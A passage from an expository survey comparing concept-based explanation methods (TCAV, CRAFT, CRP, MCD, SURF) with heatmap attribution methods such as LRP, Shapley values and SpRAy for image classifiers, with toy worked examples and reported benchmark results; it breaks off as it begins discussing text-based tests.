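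TCAV computes how fast the logit changes when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction, which is the gradient multiplied by v_i. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this rate is positive. If it is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, the score for "striped" is 0.8, regardless of how large the rates are. ACE and ICE rank their concepts in the same way.

In the last layer, the rate is w · v, where w is the list of weights for the class. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. The rate is the same for every input, so a logit's TCAV score there is 0 or 1, unless w · v is exactly zero. Almost any random direction also gets one of these scores, so a score of 1 means little without the significance test.

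ConceptSHAP computes Shapley values for concepts, where the payoff of a set of concepts is how often the best possible rule recovers the model's prediction from those concepts alone. For the OR network, suppose the two classes are the outputs 0 and 1. Without any concept, the best rule is to always answer 1, which is right for 3/4 of the inputs. Knowing "both on" doesn't raise this payoff, because 1 is still the better guess when the concept is absent. Knowing the number of bits that are on raises it to 1. The Shapley values are therefore 1/4 for "number of bits on" and 0 for "both on". They describe all inputs together, so they can't show that "both on" lowered the output at (1, 1).

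Feng and colleagues argue that this payoff measures whether concepts are sufficient for a prediction, while TCAV measures whether a concept is necessary. Their proof for TCAV assumes that the activations of every input in the class point almost exactly along w. Real classes vary more than that, so the result is a useful intuition about TCAV but not a general way to interpret its scores.

CRAFT repeatedly multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the upper part of the network, and measures the variance of the output across runs. A concept's Sobol index is the variance that remains on average when all the other multipliers are fixed, divided by the total variance. The index includes the concept's interactions with other concepts, but it doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers the output.

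CRP runs LRP's backward pass from the logit, but at the chosen layer it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero before continuing to the pixels. This produces a separate heatmap for each concept, and the channel's total relevance in the chosen layer is the concept's score. For the OR network at (1, 1), the basic rule gives each bit a relevance of 1 in the map for "number of bits on" and −1 in the map for "both on". The ordinary LRP map is the sum of the two, so it contains only zeros.

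Achtibat and colleagues state that CRP shares LRP's basic assumptions and properties, including conservation, so the scores in a concept's heatmap add up to the concept's relevance. But this fails when biases absorb relevance. Under the basic rule, the scores in the heatmap for "both on" add up to −2, although the concept's relevance is −1. Using z-plus in the first layer gives the right total.

### Where the methods agree

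In the last layer, several of these methods give identical scores. Suppose that the logit is w · h + b and that the hidden vector h is exactly the sum of the concept parts u_i v_i. Substituting the sum for h gives

logit = b + Σ_i c_i, where c_i = u_i (w · v_i)

**Removal.** Setting u_i to zero deletes the term c_i and leaves the others unchanged, so the logit falls by c_i.

If missing concepts have coefficients of zero, adding concept i to a coalition raises the payoff by c_i, whichever concepts are already present. Its **Shapley value**, the average of this increase over all orders in which concepts can join, is therefore also c_i.

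**Basic LRP** assigns relevance h_j w_j to unit j of the hidden layer. Concept i contributes u_i v_ij to that unit's activation h_j, where v_ij is the j-th entry of v_i, so it receives a share u_i v_ij / h_j of the unit's relevance. This equals u_i v_ij w_j, and summing over all units gives u_i (w · v_i) = c_i. If h_j is zero, this share is undefined, but with NMF every concept's contribution to that unit is then also zero, so there is no relevance to distribute.

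Fel and colleagues derive the same formula for removal and for the gradient multiplied by the coefficient. For Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference, their appendix gives half of c_i. This appears to be a mistake, because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and the halved scores would add up to only half the required total.

Other methods give different numbers even in this simple case. RISE, originally a method for pixels, averages the output over random multipliers while keeping one concept at full strength. The next table shows all these scores for the OR network at (1, 1), with the two hidden units as concepts.

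| Method | Number of bits on | Both on |
|---|---|---|
| removal, Shapley values, basic LRP, Integrated Gradients | 2 | −1 |
| RISE | 1.5 | 0 |
| gradient (TCAV before counting signs) | 1 | −1 |
| Sobol index (CRAFT) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the last layer, the Sobol index is c_i² divided by the sum of all the squares, so a concept that lowers the logit by 3 outranks one that raises it by 2. Visser and colleagues use Integrated Gradients instead because they want signed scores. The gradient alone does not depend on the coefficient, so a concept gets the same score whether the image contains a lot of it or none.

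Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times coefficient, Integrated Gradients, removal and RISE are all optimal in the last layer on three tests of faithfulness. Two tests remove or insert concepts in order of score and track the logit, so they depend only on that order. The third uses a correlation, which doesn't change if we rescale all the scores or add the same constant to each. That is why RISE can be optimal although it gives "both on" a score of 0. The theorem therefore supports trusting the ranking of concepts but not the size of their scores.

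The formula can also compare two classes. Visser and colleagues score how much each concept contributed to the difference between the logits for "beagle" and "English foxhound". In the last layer, this contribution is the concept's score for one class minus its score for the other. One concept that was important for "beagle" mattered much less for the comparison, because it also raised the logit for the foxhound. Another clearly favoured the foxhound, although it had been learned from beagle images. Such comparisons don't require concepts, since LRP and Shapley values can also explain the difference between two logits in terms of pixels.

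### Other references and deeper layers

The agreement depends on replacing removed concepts by zero. If we use the mean coefficient instead, removal and Shapley values change but LRP doesn't, as in a linear model of the inputs. For a concept with a negative weight, this can reverse the sign of the score. For example, if grass counts against the class, a photograph with some grass, but less than usual, would get a positive score for grass instead of a negative one.

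A conditional imputer changes the scores more. In the OR network, knowing that two bits are on makes "both on" certain, and vice versa. The table gives the scores for "number of bits on" and "both on" at (1, 1).

| Replacement for a removed concept | Removal (PredDiff) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
| its mean over the four inputs | 1 and −3/4 | 1 and −3/4 |
| values that fit the other concept | 0 and 0 | 1/8 and 1/8 |

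The last row is the same as the PredDiff and Shapley scores of the two bits. The two concepts carry the same information at this input, so moving from inputs to concepts hasn't removed the redundancy problem.

Replacing a concept by zero avoids this result but can create impossible activations. For example, if we set "number of bits on" to 0 and leave "both on" at 1, no input produces that state. This does little harm in the last layer, because the output is only a weighted sum. Earlier layers are followed by nonlinear ones, so impossible activations there cause the same problems as impossible inputs. A concept's contribution in these earlier layers also depends on which other concepts are present, so removal, Shapley values and LRP can disagree even with a reference of zero.

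Fel and colleagues tested eight attribution methods at several depths of ResNet50, and on average the scores became more faithful towards the end of the network. This supports their recommendation to use the penultimate layer. However, the scores are easy to compute there because most of the network's computation is already done. The scores show how the logit depends on a concept, but not how the concept depends on the image. Explaining that still requires a heatmap for the concept or a set of example images.

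The proof also assumes an exact reconstruction. With NMF, the part of the activations that the concepts miss also contributes to the logit, but this contribution isn't assigned to any concept. Visser and colleagues tested their rankings on both the reconstruction and the original activations. They found that the order and direction of the scores held up, but they advise caution about the scores' absolute size.

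### Relevance or activation?

The simplest score is the concept's activation, which needs no attribution method, but Achtibat and colleagues show that it can mislead. Four channels of a VGG-16 network respond to buttons and keys, and all four are active for a photograph of a remote control. For the class "remote control", the two channels that represent round buttons mostly receive positive relevance, the channel for keyboard layouts receives negative relevance, and the fourth receives none. For a photograph of a laptop and the class "laptop computer", the signs are nearly reversed. We can tell from the activations that all four patterns are present, but not which counted for or against the class.

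Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compared relevance with activation on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, treating each unit or channel as a concept. Several of them had also developed CRP. They grouped the concept scores of many images of a class into one or more typical profiles, called prototypes, and evaluated these with five measures:

- Faithfulness: how far the class's logit falls when they set concepts to zero in the order given by the nearest prototype.
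- Stability: how similar the prototypes are when they come from different subsets of the data.
- Sparseness: how strongly the scores concentrate on a few concepts.
- Coverage: how often the prototypes assign a new image to the right one of eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.
- Outlier detection: how well the prototypes separate those eight classes from five others of the same family. Chance is 50.

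The table gives the results on ImageNet in the order VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0, averaged over layers. Higher is better throughout.

| Measure | LRP, epsilon rule | Highest activation | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 | 11.1, 13.1, 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 | 98.7, 98.8, 92.8 |
| Sparseness | 37.1, 36.6, 37.0 | 7.1, 4.9, 9.8 | 11.4, 12.2, 24.0 |
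| Coverage | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 | 24.8, 41.6, 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 | 55.8, 60.8, 60.2 |

Relevance was more faithful on all three networks. Its advantage over the better activation score was only 0.3 on VGG-16 and 1.1 on the other two, though the standard errors of about 0.1 or less suggest that most of it is real. The highest activation gave more stable prototypes than relevance. The large gaps in coverage and outlier detection are harder to interpret because relevance starts from the logit of a particular class, so two images with the same activations get different scores if we explain different classes. This probably makes the classes easier to separate whether or not the scores describe each prediction well.

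Dreyer and colleagues also tested gradient times activation. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, its faithfulness scores were 12.2 and 14.2, the same as the epsilon rule's, as expected, since the two methods nearly coincide in ReLU networks. On EfficientNet-B0, which uses a different activation function, it scored 6.7 against 7.4 for LRP. They left out SHAP and GradCAM, another heatmap method, as inefficient or inapplicable, so the comparison doesn't show whether Shapley values would produce better concept scores.

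### What concept scores inherit

Schrouff and colleagues showed that TCAV can report a concept that the network doesn't use. They trained a small network to recognise whether a bar in a synthetic image was vertical or horizontal. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. Its activations nevertheless encoded colour, and TCAV found a significant effect of colour in two of the three layers. The gradients in the colour direction were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs, so the difference in size didn't affect the score.

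We also can't tell from a large gradient in the direction of "striped" whether more stripes would raise the probability of "zebra" from 10% to 90% or only from 90% to 92%. Gradient-based heatmaps have the same problem. Schrouff and colleagues therefore scored concepts with a version of Integrated Gradients instead. With a black image as the reference, colour scored close to 0, while orientation scored about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. If the reference is the image's own activations with some of the concept removed, the score equals the change in output caused by the removal, so it is occlusion applied to a concept.

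This fixed one weakness but made the score depend on a reference, as usual. Schrouff and colleagues tried black and white images, inputs with a neutral prediction and activations without the concept as references, and concluded that the best choice differs between applications. Their score also lacks completeness.

The choice of attribution method can change the result of an audit. For the ImageNet class "basketball", TCAV gave scores of 0.85 for a gender concept and 0.91 for a race concept, which would suggest that the network relies on both. The integrated score did not distinguish either concept from directions trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the network unbiased. Both analyses used the same concepts and network, so the disagreement comes from how the two methods assign credit.

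Heatmaps and concept explanations thus differ mainly in which variables they score. Comparing an LRP heatmap with concepts ranked by Sobol indices changes both the variables and the attribution method, so either could cause a difference in the results. To measure what the concepts add, we would have to score pixels and concepts with the same method and comparable references.

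## When does a concept explanation say more than a heatmap?

A concept explanation adds information to a heatmap only if it divides a region's contribution among several patterns and there is a reason for dividing it that way. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that a single concept covering a whole dog gives no more information than LRP, PredDiff or Shapley values. Such a concept would still do extremely well in a test that paints concepts out of the picture, because the network stops predicting "dog" as soon as the first concept is removed.

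### How MCD divides a heatmap

Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) scores concepts in the last hidden layer of an image network. In ResNet50, that layer has 7 by 7 positions for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and the 2,048 activations at each position form a feature vector. MCD collects feature vectors from many images and sorts them into groups that each lie close to their own subspace.

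The sorting step, called sparse subspace clustering, tries to write each feature vector as a weighted sum of as few others as possible. If all fur vectors are mixtures of the same 40 directions, about 40 fur vectors are enough to build another one, and wheel vectors help little. The weights therefore indicate which vectors belong together. K-means instead groups vectors that are near each other, so it may separate a weak response to fur from a strong one even if both point in the same direction.

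MCD then runs PCA within each group and keeps the leading directions, which span the concept's subspace. A concept can therefore have dozens of dimensions. The directions orthogonal to all the concepts form a leftover subspace.

Once we have the subspaces, we can split a feature vector φ into one part φ_l for each concept and one for the leftover. If φ is the average over all positions and w contains the weights for the class, then

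logit = b + Σ_l r_l, where r_l = φ_l · w

This is the last-layer formula from the previous section, with a subspace in place of a single direction. The length of φ_l measures how strongly the concept is present, and its relevance r_l measures how much it counted for or against the class. On ResNet50v2, a ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure, the positive parts of the relevance maps had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the presence maps.

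We can also apply the formula at each position to get a heatmap for every concept. Computing φ · w at each position without splitting φ gives the class activation map, an older kind of heatmap. The concept heatmaps, including the one for the leftover, add up to the class activation map at every position.

Vielhaben and colleagues obtained five concepts for a photograph of a police van and suggest that they represent windows with livery, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most of the logit. Only the leftover, which mainly covered the background, counted against "police van".

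### The sum doesn't reveal the parts

The concept heatmaps add up to the class activation map, but the map alone is not enough to recover them, because it reduces the 2,048 activations at each position to one number.

A layer with two activations is enough to show what information a class activation map loses. Suppose the weights are w = (2, −1) and each activation is treated as a concept. A position with activations (3, 1) contributes 6 − 1 = 5 to the logit, and one with activations (2.5, 0) contributes 5 − 0 = 5. Both positions have the same colour in the map, although the second concept counts against the class in one and is absent from the other. Two predictions can therefore have the same heatmap but different concept explanations. This meets the test of added information proposed at the start.

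MCD passes this test, but so would almost any way of splitting the vector, including a random one. Some concepts fail it, such as the direction w itself when it is the only concept. The leftover is then at right angles to w and contributes nothing, so in every image the concept's relevance is φ · w, the whole logit apart from the constant b. Its heatmap is the class activation map, so the concept adds nothing new.

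### Many splits are complete

MCD's relevances add up to the logit whichever subspaces we choose, so completeness can't justify a particular split, just as it couldn't for pixel scores. Take the position with activations (3, 1) and the weights (2, −1) again, and split its contribution of 5 along different pairs of directions:

| Directions | Parts of (3, 1) | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 6 and −1 |
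| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 2) and (1, −1) | 2 and 3 |
| (1, 0) and (−47, 1) | (50, 0) and (−47, 1) | 100 and −95 |

In the first row one concept counts against the class, and in the second both count in favour. If the two directions are at right angles, each relevance must lie between about −1.04 and 6.04. Without that restriction, it can be any number. MCD doesn't require right angles, because nothing in a network's training puts related patterns such as "head" and "fur" at right angles. As a result, its scores depend more on exactly where the subspaces lie.

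Vielhaben and colleagues call the decomposition unique, which is correct once we have fixed the subspaces. (Strictly, it isn't enough that no two of them overlap, as they assume. The lines along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet only at zero, yet we can split (3, 1) among them in infinitely many ways. With about five subspaces of 44 dimensions in a space of 2,048, this is unlikely to matter.)

The case for MCD's split therefore depends on the clustering. If real feature vectors lie close to a few separate subspaces, those subspaces describe how the network arranges its activations, and the third row of the table would be an unreasonable choice. But whether the vectors do lie close to such subspaces has to be tested on each network, and adding up the relevances can't test it.

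### Removing concepts from photographs

Vielhaben and colleagues tested their concepts on ResNet50v2 with ten ImageNet classes, including golden retriever, zebra and police van. They divided each image into regions by assigning every location to the concept most strongly present there. They then painted over the regions in order of relevance, using an algorithm that extends the surrounding colours into the gap, and measured how often the network still classified the image correctly. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of the image removed, because otherwise a method with large regions would look better just by removing more of the image at each step.

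Two of the five methods compared use orthogonal concepts: plain PCA and a version of MCD with rotated subspaces. For both, accuracy fell when the first concept was removed and then hardly changed, so each found only one relevant concept. In a photograph of a golden retriever, neither method separated the head from the fur, but MCD with sparse subspace clustering did. Its accuracy curve also fell more steeply than those of the remaining two methods, ACE and a k-means version of MCD.

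The result supports MCD over the other concept methods, though some of the comparisons were uneven. ACE has no scores for individual images, so its concepts were removed in the order of their TCAV scores for the whole class. PCA represented ICE, but ICE can also use NMF, which doesn't require concepts to be at right angles and wasn't tested here. The curve alone also can't identify the best method. A steep fall is a good sign only if it takes several concepts rather than one, and someone has to decide how many are enough.

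A more serious gap for the comparison with heatmaps is that nobody painted over regions ranked by LRP or PredDiff in the same experiment. Painting over a region removes everything in it, whether the network responded to its colour, texture or shape, so the experiment tests whether the regions containing the concepts matter. Heatmaps are also meant to show which regions matter. A heatmap combined with an ordinary image segmentation program, with head and fur as separate regions, might have produced an equally steep curve.

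### Few concepts or few dimensions?

A good explanation should also be short. To compare methods on this, Vielhaben and colleagues define a completeness score, the share of the squared length of w that lies inside the concepts:

η = 1 − |w_⊥|² / |w|²

Here w_⊥ is the part of w in the leftover subspace. They added concepts until η reached 0.5 and counted how many they needed. The first two columns of numbers are their averages over the ten classes. The last two are calculated from those averages, so they are approximate.

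| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | η expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD, sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 0.10 |
| MCD, k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | 0.10 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 0.07 |

To cover w, MCD needs about 30 times fewer concepts than PCA but about 45% more dimensions. MCD's explanation is shorter because it groups 44 directions together and counts them as one concept. We could also put PCA's 147 directions into five groups and report five concepts with a score of 0.5. For both methods, the important question is whether the groups mean anything.

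The number of concepts isn't enough to rank the methods. The single concept along w would beat every method in the table, with one concept, one dimension and η = 1. Of the methods in the table, k-means needs the fewest concepts, but Vielhaben and colleagues rank it below sparse subspace clustering because its concepts are too similar. The average angle between two k-means concepts is about 48 degrees, compared with 68 degrees for MCD, and in example images the k-means concepts looked very broad and were difficult to distinguish. This argument is sensible but relies partly on visual inspection.

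The last column shows the expected score for subspaces unrelated to the class. A random subspace with 212 of the 2,048 dimensions contains, on average, about 10% of a vector's squared length. A score of 0.5 is about five times that, so MCD's concepts capture directions that the classifier uses. The other half of w's squared length lies in a remaining subspace of about 1,800 dimensions, which has no interpretation except as whatever the concepts leave out.

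The score η depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image, and η = 0.5 does not mean that the concepts account for half of the logit. In the example with w = (2, −1), a concept along the first axis has a score of 4/5, but at (3, 1) it contributes 6 to a total of 5, because the second axis contributes −1.

A concept explanation can still reveal differences between models that no collection of heatmaps shows directly. With five concepts per class, the score for how much of a model's weights the concepts covered was 0.89 for ResNet50, 0.84 for a transformer called Swin, and 0.49 for ResNet50v2. The two ResNets have the same architecture, and their accuracies on these classes were 80% and 84%. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the newer training procedure gave ResNet50v2 a richer feature space, since even 30 concepts covered less of its weights than three did for ResNet50.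 Their description of the difference is inconsistent. For photographs of station wagons, they first describe ResNet50's concepts as narrower than ResNet50v2's, then as broader in a summary one paragraph later.

### Several patterns in one place

Concepts should help most when two patterns occupy the same pixels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) illustrates this with background texture and colour cast. Both can cover a whole photograph, so a heatmap that marks the background can't separate them. In the network's deeper layers, different channels may respond to the two patterns, and then each has its own relevance.

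Their experiment with portraits shows an intermediate case. They trained a classifier to recognise smiles in pictures that all had a watermark in the corner, usually bold if the person was smiling and faint if not. LRP heatmaps marked the corner, sometimes more strongly than the mouth, so they exposed the problem without any concepts. But since every picture had a watermark, its location alone doesn't explain the error. One can work out that the network responded to the watermark's opacity only by comparing several heatmaps and noticing that a bold watermark counts for "smiling" and against "not smiling".

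Object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise, are another difficult case for heatmaps. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) point out that a detector's heatmaps often look much like the detected object. A frisbee-shaped heatmap, for example, does little to explain why the detector found a frisbee.

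One study applied Concept Relevance Propagation to the object detector YOLOv6 and calculated how much of each channel's positive relevance fell outside the object's box. Some of the channels that supported "frisbee" responded to dogs. When the researchers painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one.

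An ordinary heatmap probably contained this information too. The concept heatmaps add up to the LRP map, apart from what biases absorb, so the dog's relevance was in that map unless other channels cancelled it. But it would have been easy to overlook as a faint patch beside a bright frisbee. Separating the channels allowed an automatic search of hundreds of them for relevance outside the box. The next step, painting out the dog, was plain occlusion. Someone who already suspected that the dog affected the prediction could have done that, or computed a PredDiff score for the dog, without concepts.

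A concept's name also needs checking for each class. One channel in the same detector responded to waves around boats, the folds of blankets on beds and the feathers of birds. A label such as "water", chosen from the boat pictures, would be wrong for beds and birds.

### What clustered heatmaps can find

Researchers can also compute thousands of heatmaps and look for regularities. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), with an algorithm called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and sorts them into clusters. A person then looks at each cluster and decides what it represents.

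Lapuschkin and colleagues first applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, which recognised horses very well. SpRAy found four clusters of horse pictures. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it lay on a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

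Individual heatmaps had already revealed the tag, but SpRAy also showed that a neural network trained on the same 20 classes recognised some aeroplanes by the borders of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. They had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used the borders. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

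This is the best reply supporters of attribution have. The clusters describe a model's behaviour over a whole class, which Kim and colleagues had said heatmaps couldn't do, and nobody had to define a concept or find a direction in a hidden layer. But in the horse results, SpRAy split one pattern, the source tag, into two clusters, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. SpRAy compares heatmaps place by place, so it presumably separated them because the tag was in a different position. A method that compares activations could have identified the tag as the same pattern in both positions.

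Delzer and Bender recommend that SpRAy cluster the relevances of a deeper layer instead of pixel relevances, because patterns that overlap in the image are often easier to separate there. This makes SpRAy more powerful, but also makes it a kind of concept method, since Concept Relevance Propagation uses the same hidden-layer relevances as its concept scores. Delzer and Bender also report that SpRAy struggled when the patterns were complex or when one group of images was very rare. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extended SpRAy to larger datasets, calls the number of clusters a critical decision. MCD users similarly have to decide how many concepts to extract.

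Vielhaben and colleagues object that people who group heatmaps by eye will find the patterns they expect. This doesn't apply to SpRAy's grouping, which is done by an algorithm, but it does apply to the manual inspection that preceded SpRAy. The overlooked aeroplane borders suggest how unreliable manual inspection can be, although missing an unexpected pattern isn't quite the same as seeing an expected one.

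Someone still has to look at each cluster or concept and name it, and neither method removes the bias from that step. MCD's names for the police van came from viewing example images, and "livery" and "windows with livery" are close enough that another viewer might have merged them. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, who later modified MCD, found that people had difficulty telling its concepts apart (*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*). But a wrong name doesn't change an MCD concept's subspace or relevance, so others can examine the same concept and correct the name. This is an advantage over browsing heatmaps, where someone's impression leaves nothing comparable to re-examine.

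### When the features already have names

These examples all use images. In a medical table with columns such as age and blood pressure, each score already belongs to a named quantity, like the income column in the bank's table. A concept method that found "blood pressure" in a hidden layer would therefore add nothing.

Scores for single features can still leave out how the features work together. Blücher and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of death, where such scores can be misleading because risk factors strengthen or weaken each other. Suppose a model adds 4 percentage points of risk for high blood pressure, 2 for smoking and another 6 for the combination, which makes 12 for a smoker with high blood pressure. Removing the high blood pressure lowers the risk by 10 points, and removing the smoking lowers it by 8. These scores suggest two strong, separate causes,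 although half of the added risk comes from the combination.

A concept such as "smoker with high blood pressure" would show this interaction, provided that the network represents the combination somewhere and the method finds it. PredDiff's joint effect also shows it, since 12 − 10 − 8 = −6, without either requirement. Attribution is simpler for two columns, but with many columns there are too many combinations to check, and concepts could help suggest which ones to examine.

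Some data, such as protein sequences, fall between tables and photographs. Blücher and colleagues also mention models that read the sequences of two proteins and predict whether the proteins will bind to each other. Each feature is a named amino acid, but a biologist wants to find the binding site, which involves many amino acids in both sequences. Blücher and colleagues propose looking for it by measuring interactions between groups of features. As with the wheels of a car, this works without concepts if someone already knows which groups to try.

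## Are concept explanations as faithful to the model as feature attributions?

Splitting a heatmap into concepts tells a reader more about the model only if the model uses those concepts. Researchers have tested whether it does in several ways, but they have seldom run the same tests on heatmaps. In the two direct comparisons below, the concept explanations scored higher, but the design of each test favored them.

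### Removing pixels in order of importance

The usual test of a heatmap's faithfulness is deletion:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by their scores in the heatmap.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a reference input, such as black, and run the model again.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole picture is gone, and record the probability of the class at each step.
4. Calculate the area under the curve. A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell early.

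Insertion starts with an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the order that deletion removes them, so a large area under the curve is good.

Suppose a photograph has four patches and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Removing the patches one at a time in the order ranked by one heatmap lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the area under the curve is 0.30. Another heatmap's order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, for an area of about 0.53. The first heatmap scores better because its area is smaller.

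The choice of reference input can reverse such a result. For example, the model f(x, y) = 2x + y outputs 5 at the input (1, 3). LRP's basic rule gives x a score of 2 and y a score of 3, so it ranks y first. If x has a mean of 0 and y a mean of 2.5, Shapley values and PredDiff give scores of 2 and 0.5, so they rank x first.

| Replacement | Output after removing y first (LRP's order) | Output after removing x first (Shapley's and PredDiff's order) |
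|---|---|---|
| zero | 2 | 3 |
| the mean | 4.5 | 3 |

LRP scores higher than Shapley values and PredDiff when the test fills removed features with zeros, and lower when it fills them with means. Each method does best when the test uses the same reference as the method. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) reported in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that tests with different fillings can produce contradictory rankings.

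Researchers have applied deletion to concepts in at least three ways. Some remove the concept from the image, as ACE does by painting its segments grey and the MCD experiment described earlier did by filling them with surrounding colours. CDISCO, a method based on matrix decomposition, zeroes the weights associated with a concept. CRAFT zeroes the concept's coefficient in the hidden layer.

Kumar and Ahuja raise two objections to all of these deletion tests. A fair deletion would remove one concept completely and leave the others untouched, but nobody knows how to guarantee that. The altered picture or activations may also be unrealistic, a problem that imputers already cause for Shapley values. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are too unreliable to use at all. That seems too strong, since repeating a test with several ways of filling in what was deleted can at least show whether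 a ranking depends on the filling. But the objections apply to both heatmaps and concepts, so moving from pixels to a hidden layer doesn't avoid them.

We also can't compare a concept deletion score with a heatmap's deletion score, because removing one of five concepts and removing 20% of the pixels are different interventions, even if each removes a fifth of the explanation.

### Recomputing the prediction from the explanation

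Another kind of test leaves the image unchanged and checks whether a rule, called a surrogate, can reconstruct the model's output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja argue that earlier surrogates were so powerful that they hid the explanations' weaknesses.

The ICE and ConceptSHAP tests both rely on calculations that a reader can't do in their head. ICE's test rebuilds the hidden activations from the concepts and passes them to the network's own last layer. This test doesn't use the importance scores, so they could be completely wrong without affecting the result. ConceptSHAP's test trains an additional network, with about a million parameters in the paper's experiment, to rebuild the activations.

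Their replacement, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses only multiplication and addition:

logit for class i ≈ Σ_k α_ik · p_ik

where p_ik is how much of concept k the image contains and α_ik is the concept's importance for class i. SURF then compares the result with the model's output for every class, not just the predicted one. One of its two error measures is the average absolute difference between the logits. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

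Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests by building explanations whose relative quality they knew. The best possible explanation used the last layer's own weights as concepts and importances. They then replaced first the importances and then the concepts with random numbers. The table gives the error in the probabilities for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object.

| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF |
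|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own weights | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| random importances | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| random concepts and importances | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

ICE's test missed the random importances, as expected. ConceptSHAP's test rated random concepts far above the model's own weights, which makes it useless as evidence of faithfulness in this setting. (The column shows the version trained with the usual loss for classifiers.)

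Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven concept methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. I add the random explanation from the previous table for comparison.

| Method | Error in logits | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
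| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| random concepts and importances | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

CRAFT does about as badly as random concepts on the two error measures, although its explanations usually lead to the right class. On another task, estimating age from a photograph of a face, the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction was off by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's was off by 32.6 years.

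One cause of the errors is that most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. For a photograph of a piano, SURF also requires the concepts found in pictures of beagles to reproduce the "beagle" logit. This requirement is reasonable for explaining the whole model, but strict for explaining only why the model predicted "piano".

SURF also excludes MCD's leftover subspace, because a reader can't interpret it. MCD's error is then 0.43, so its formal completeness may not help a reader who sees only the named concepts.

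Some of the error may arise because the importance scores aren't weights. SURF multiplies each concept's importance by the amount of the concept, so it needs weights. At (1, 1), the OR network's two hidden units have activations of 2 and 1. Weights of 1 and −1 give the correct output, 2 − 1 = 1, but CRAFT's Sobol indices of 0.8 and 0.2 give 1.8. A poor result therefore shows that a reader can't calculate the prediction from CRAFT's numbers, which is what Kumar and Ahuja set out to measure, but it doesn't prove that CRAFT ranks the concepts wrongly.

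Using more concepts doesn't reliably make explanations more faithful. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and both levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although an earlier deletion test had suggested that it was more faithful in general. SURF works only in the last layer, where the relation between concepts and logits is linear.

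Kumar and Ahuja didn't test any heatmaps, and SURF couldn't have been used to compare them fairly with concept explanations. A complete heatmap's scores sum to the logit, so it would get a perfect SURF score even if it put the whole logit on the top-left pixel. SURF can reveal bad concept explanations because each concept's importance for a class is fixed across images, whereas a heatmap's scores are computed anew for each image.

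### Changing one fact in a text

With generated text, researchers can know how changing one concept would alter the whole input. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to test explanations of language models. Its concepts are facts about a person, such as gender or work experience, rather than directions in a hidden layer.

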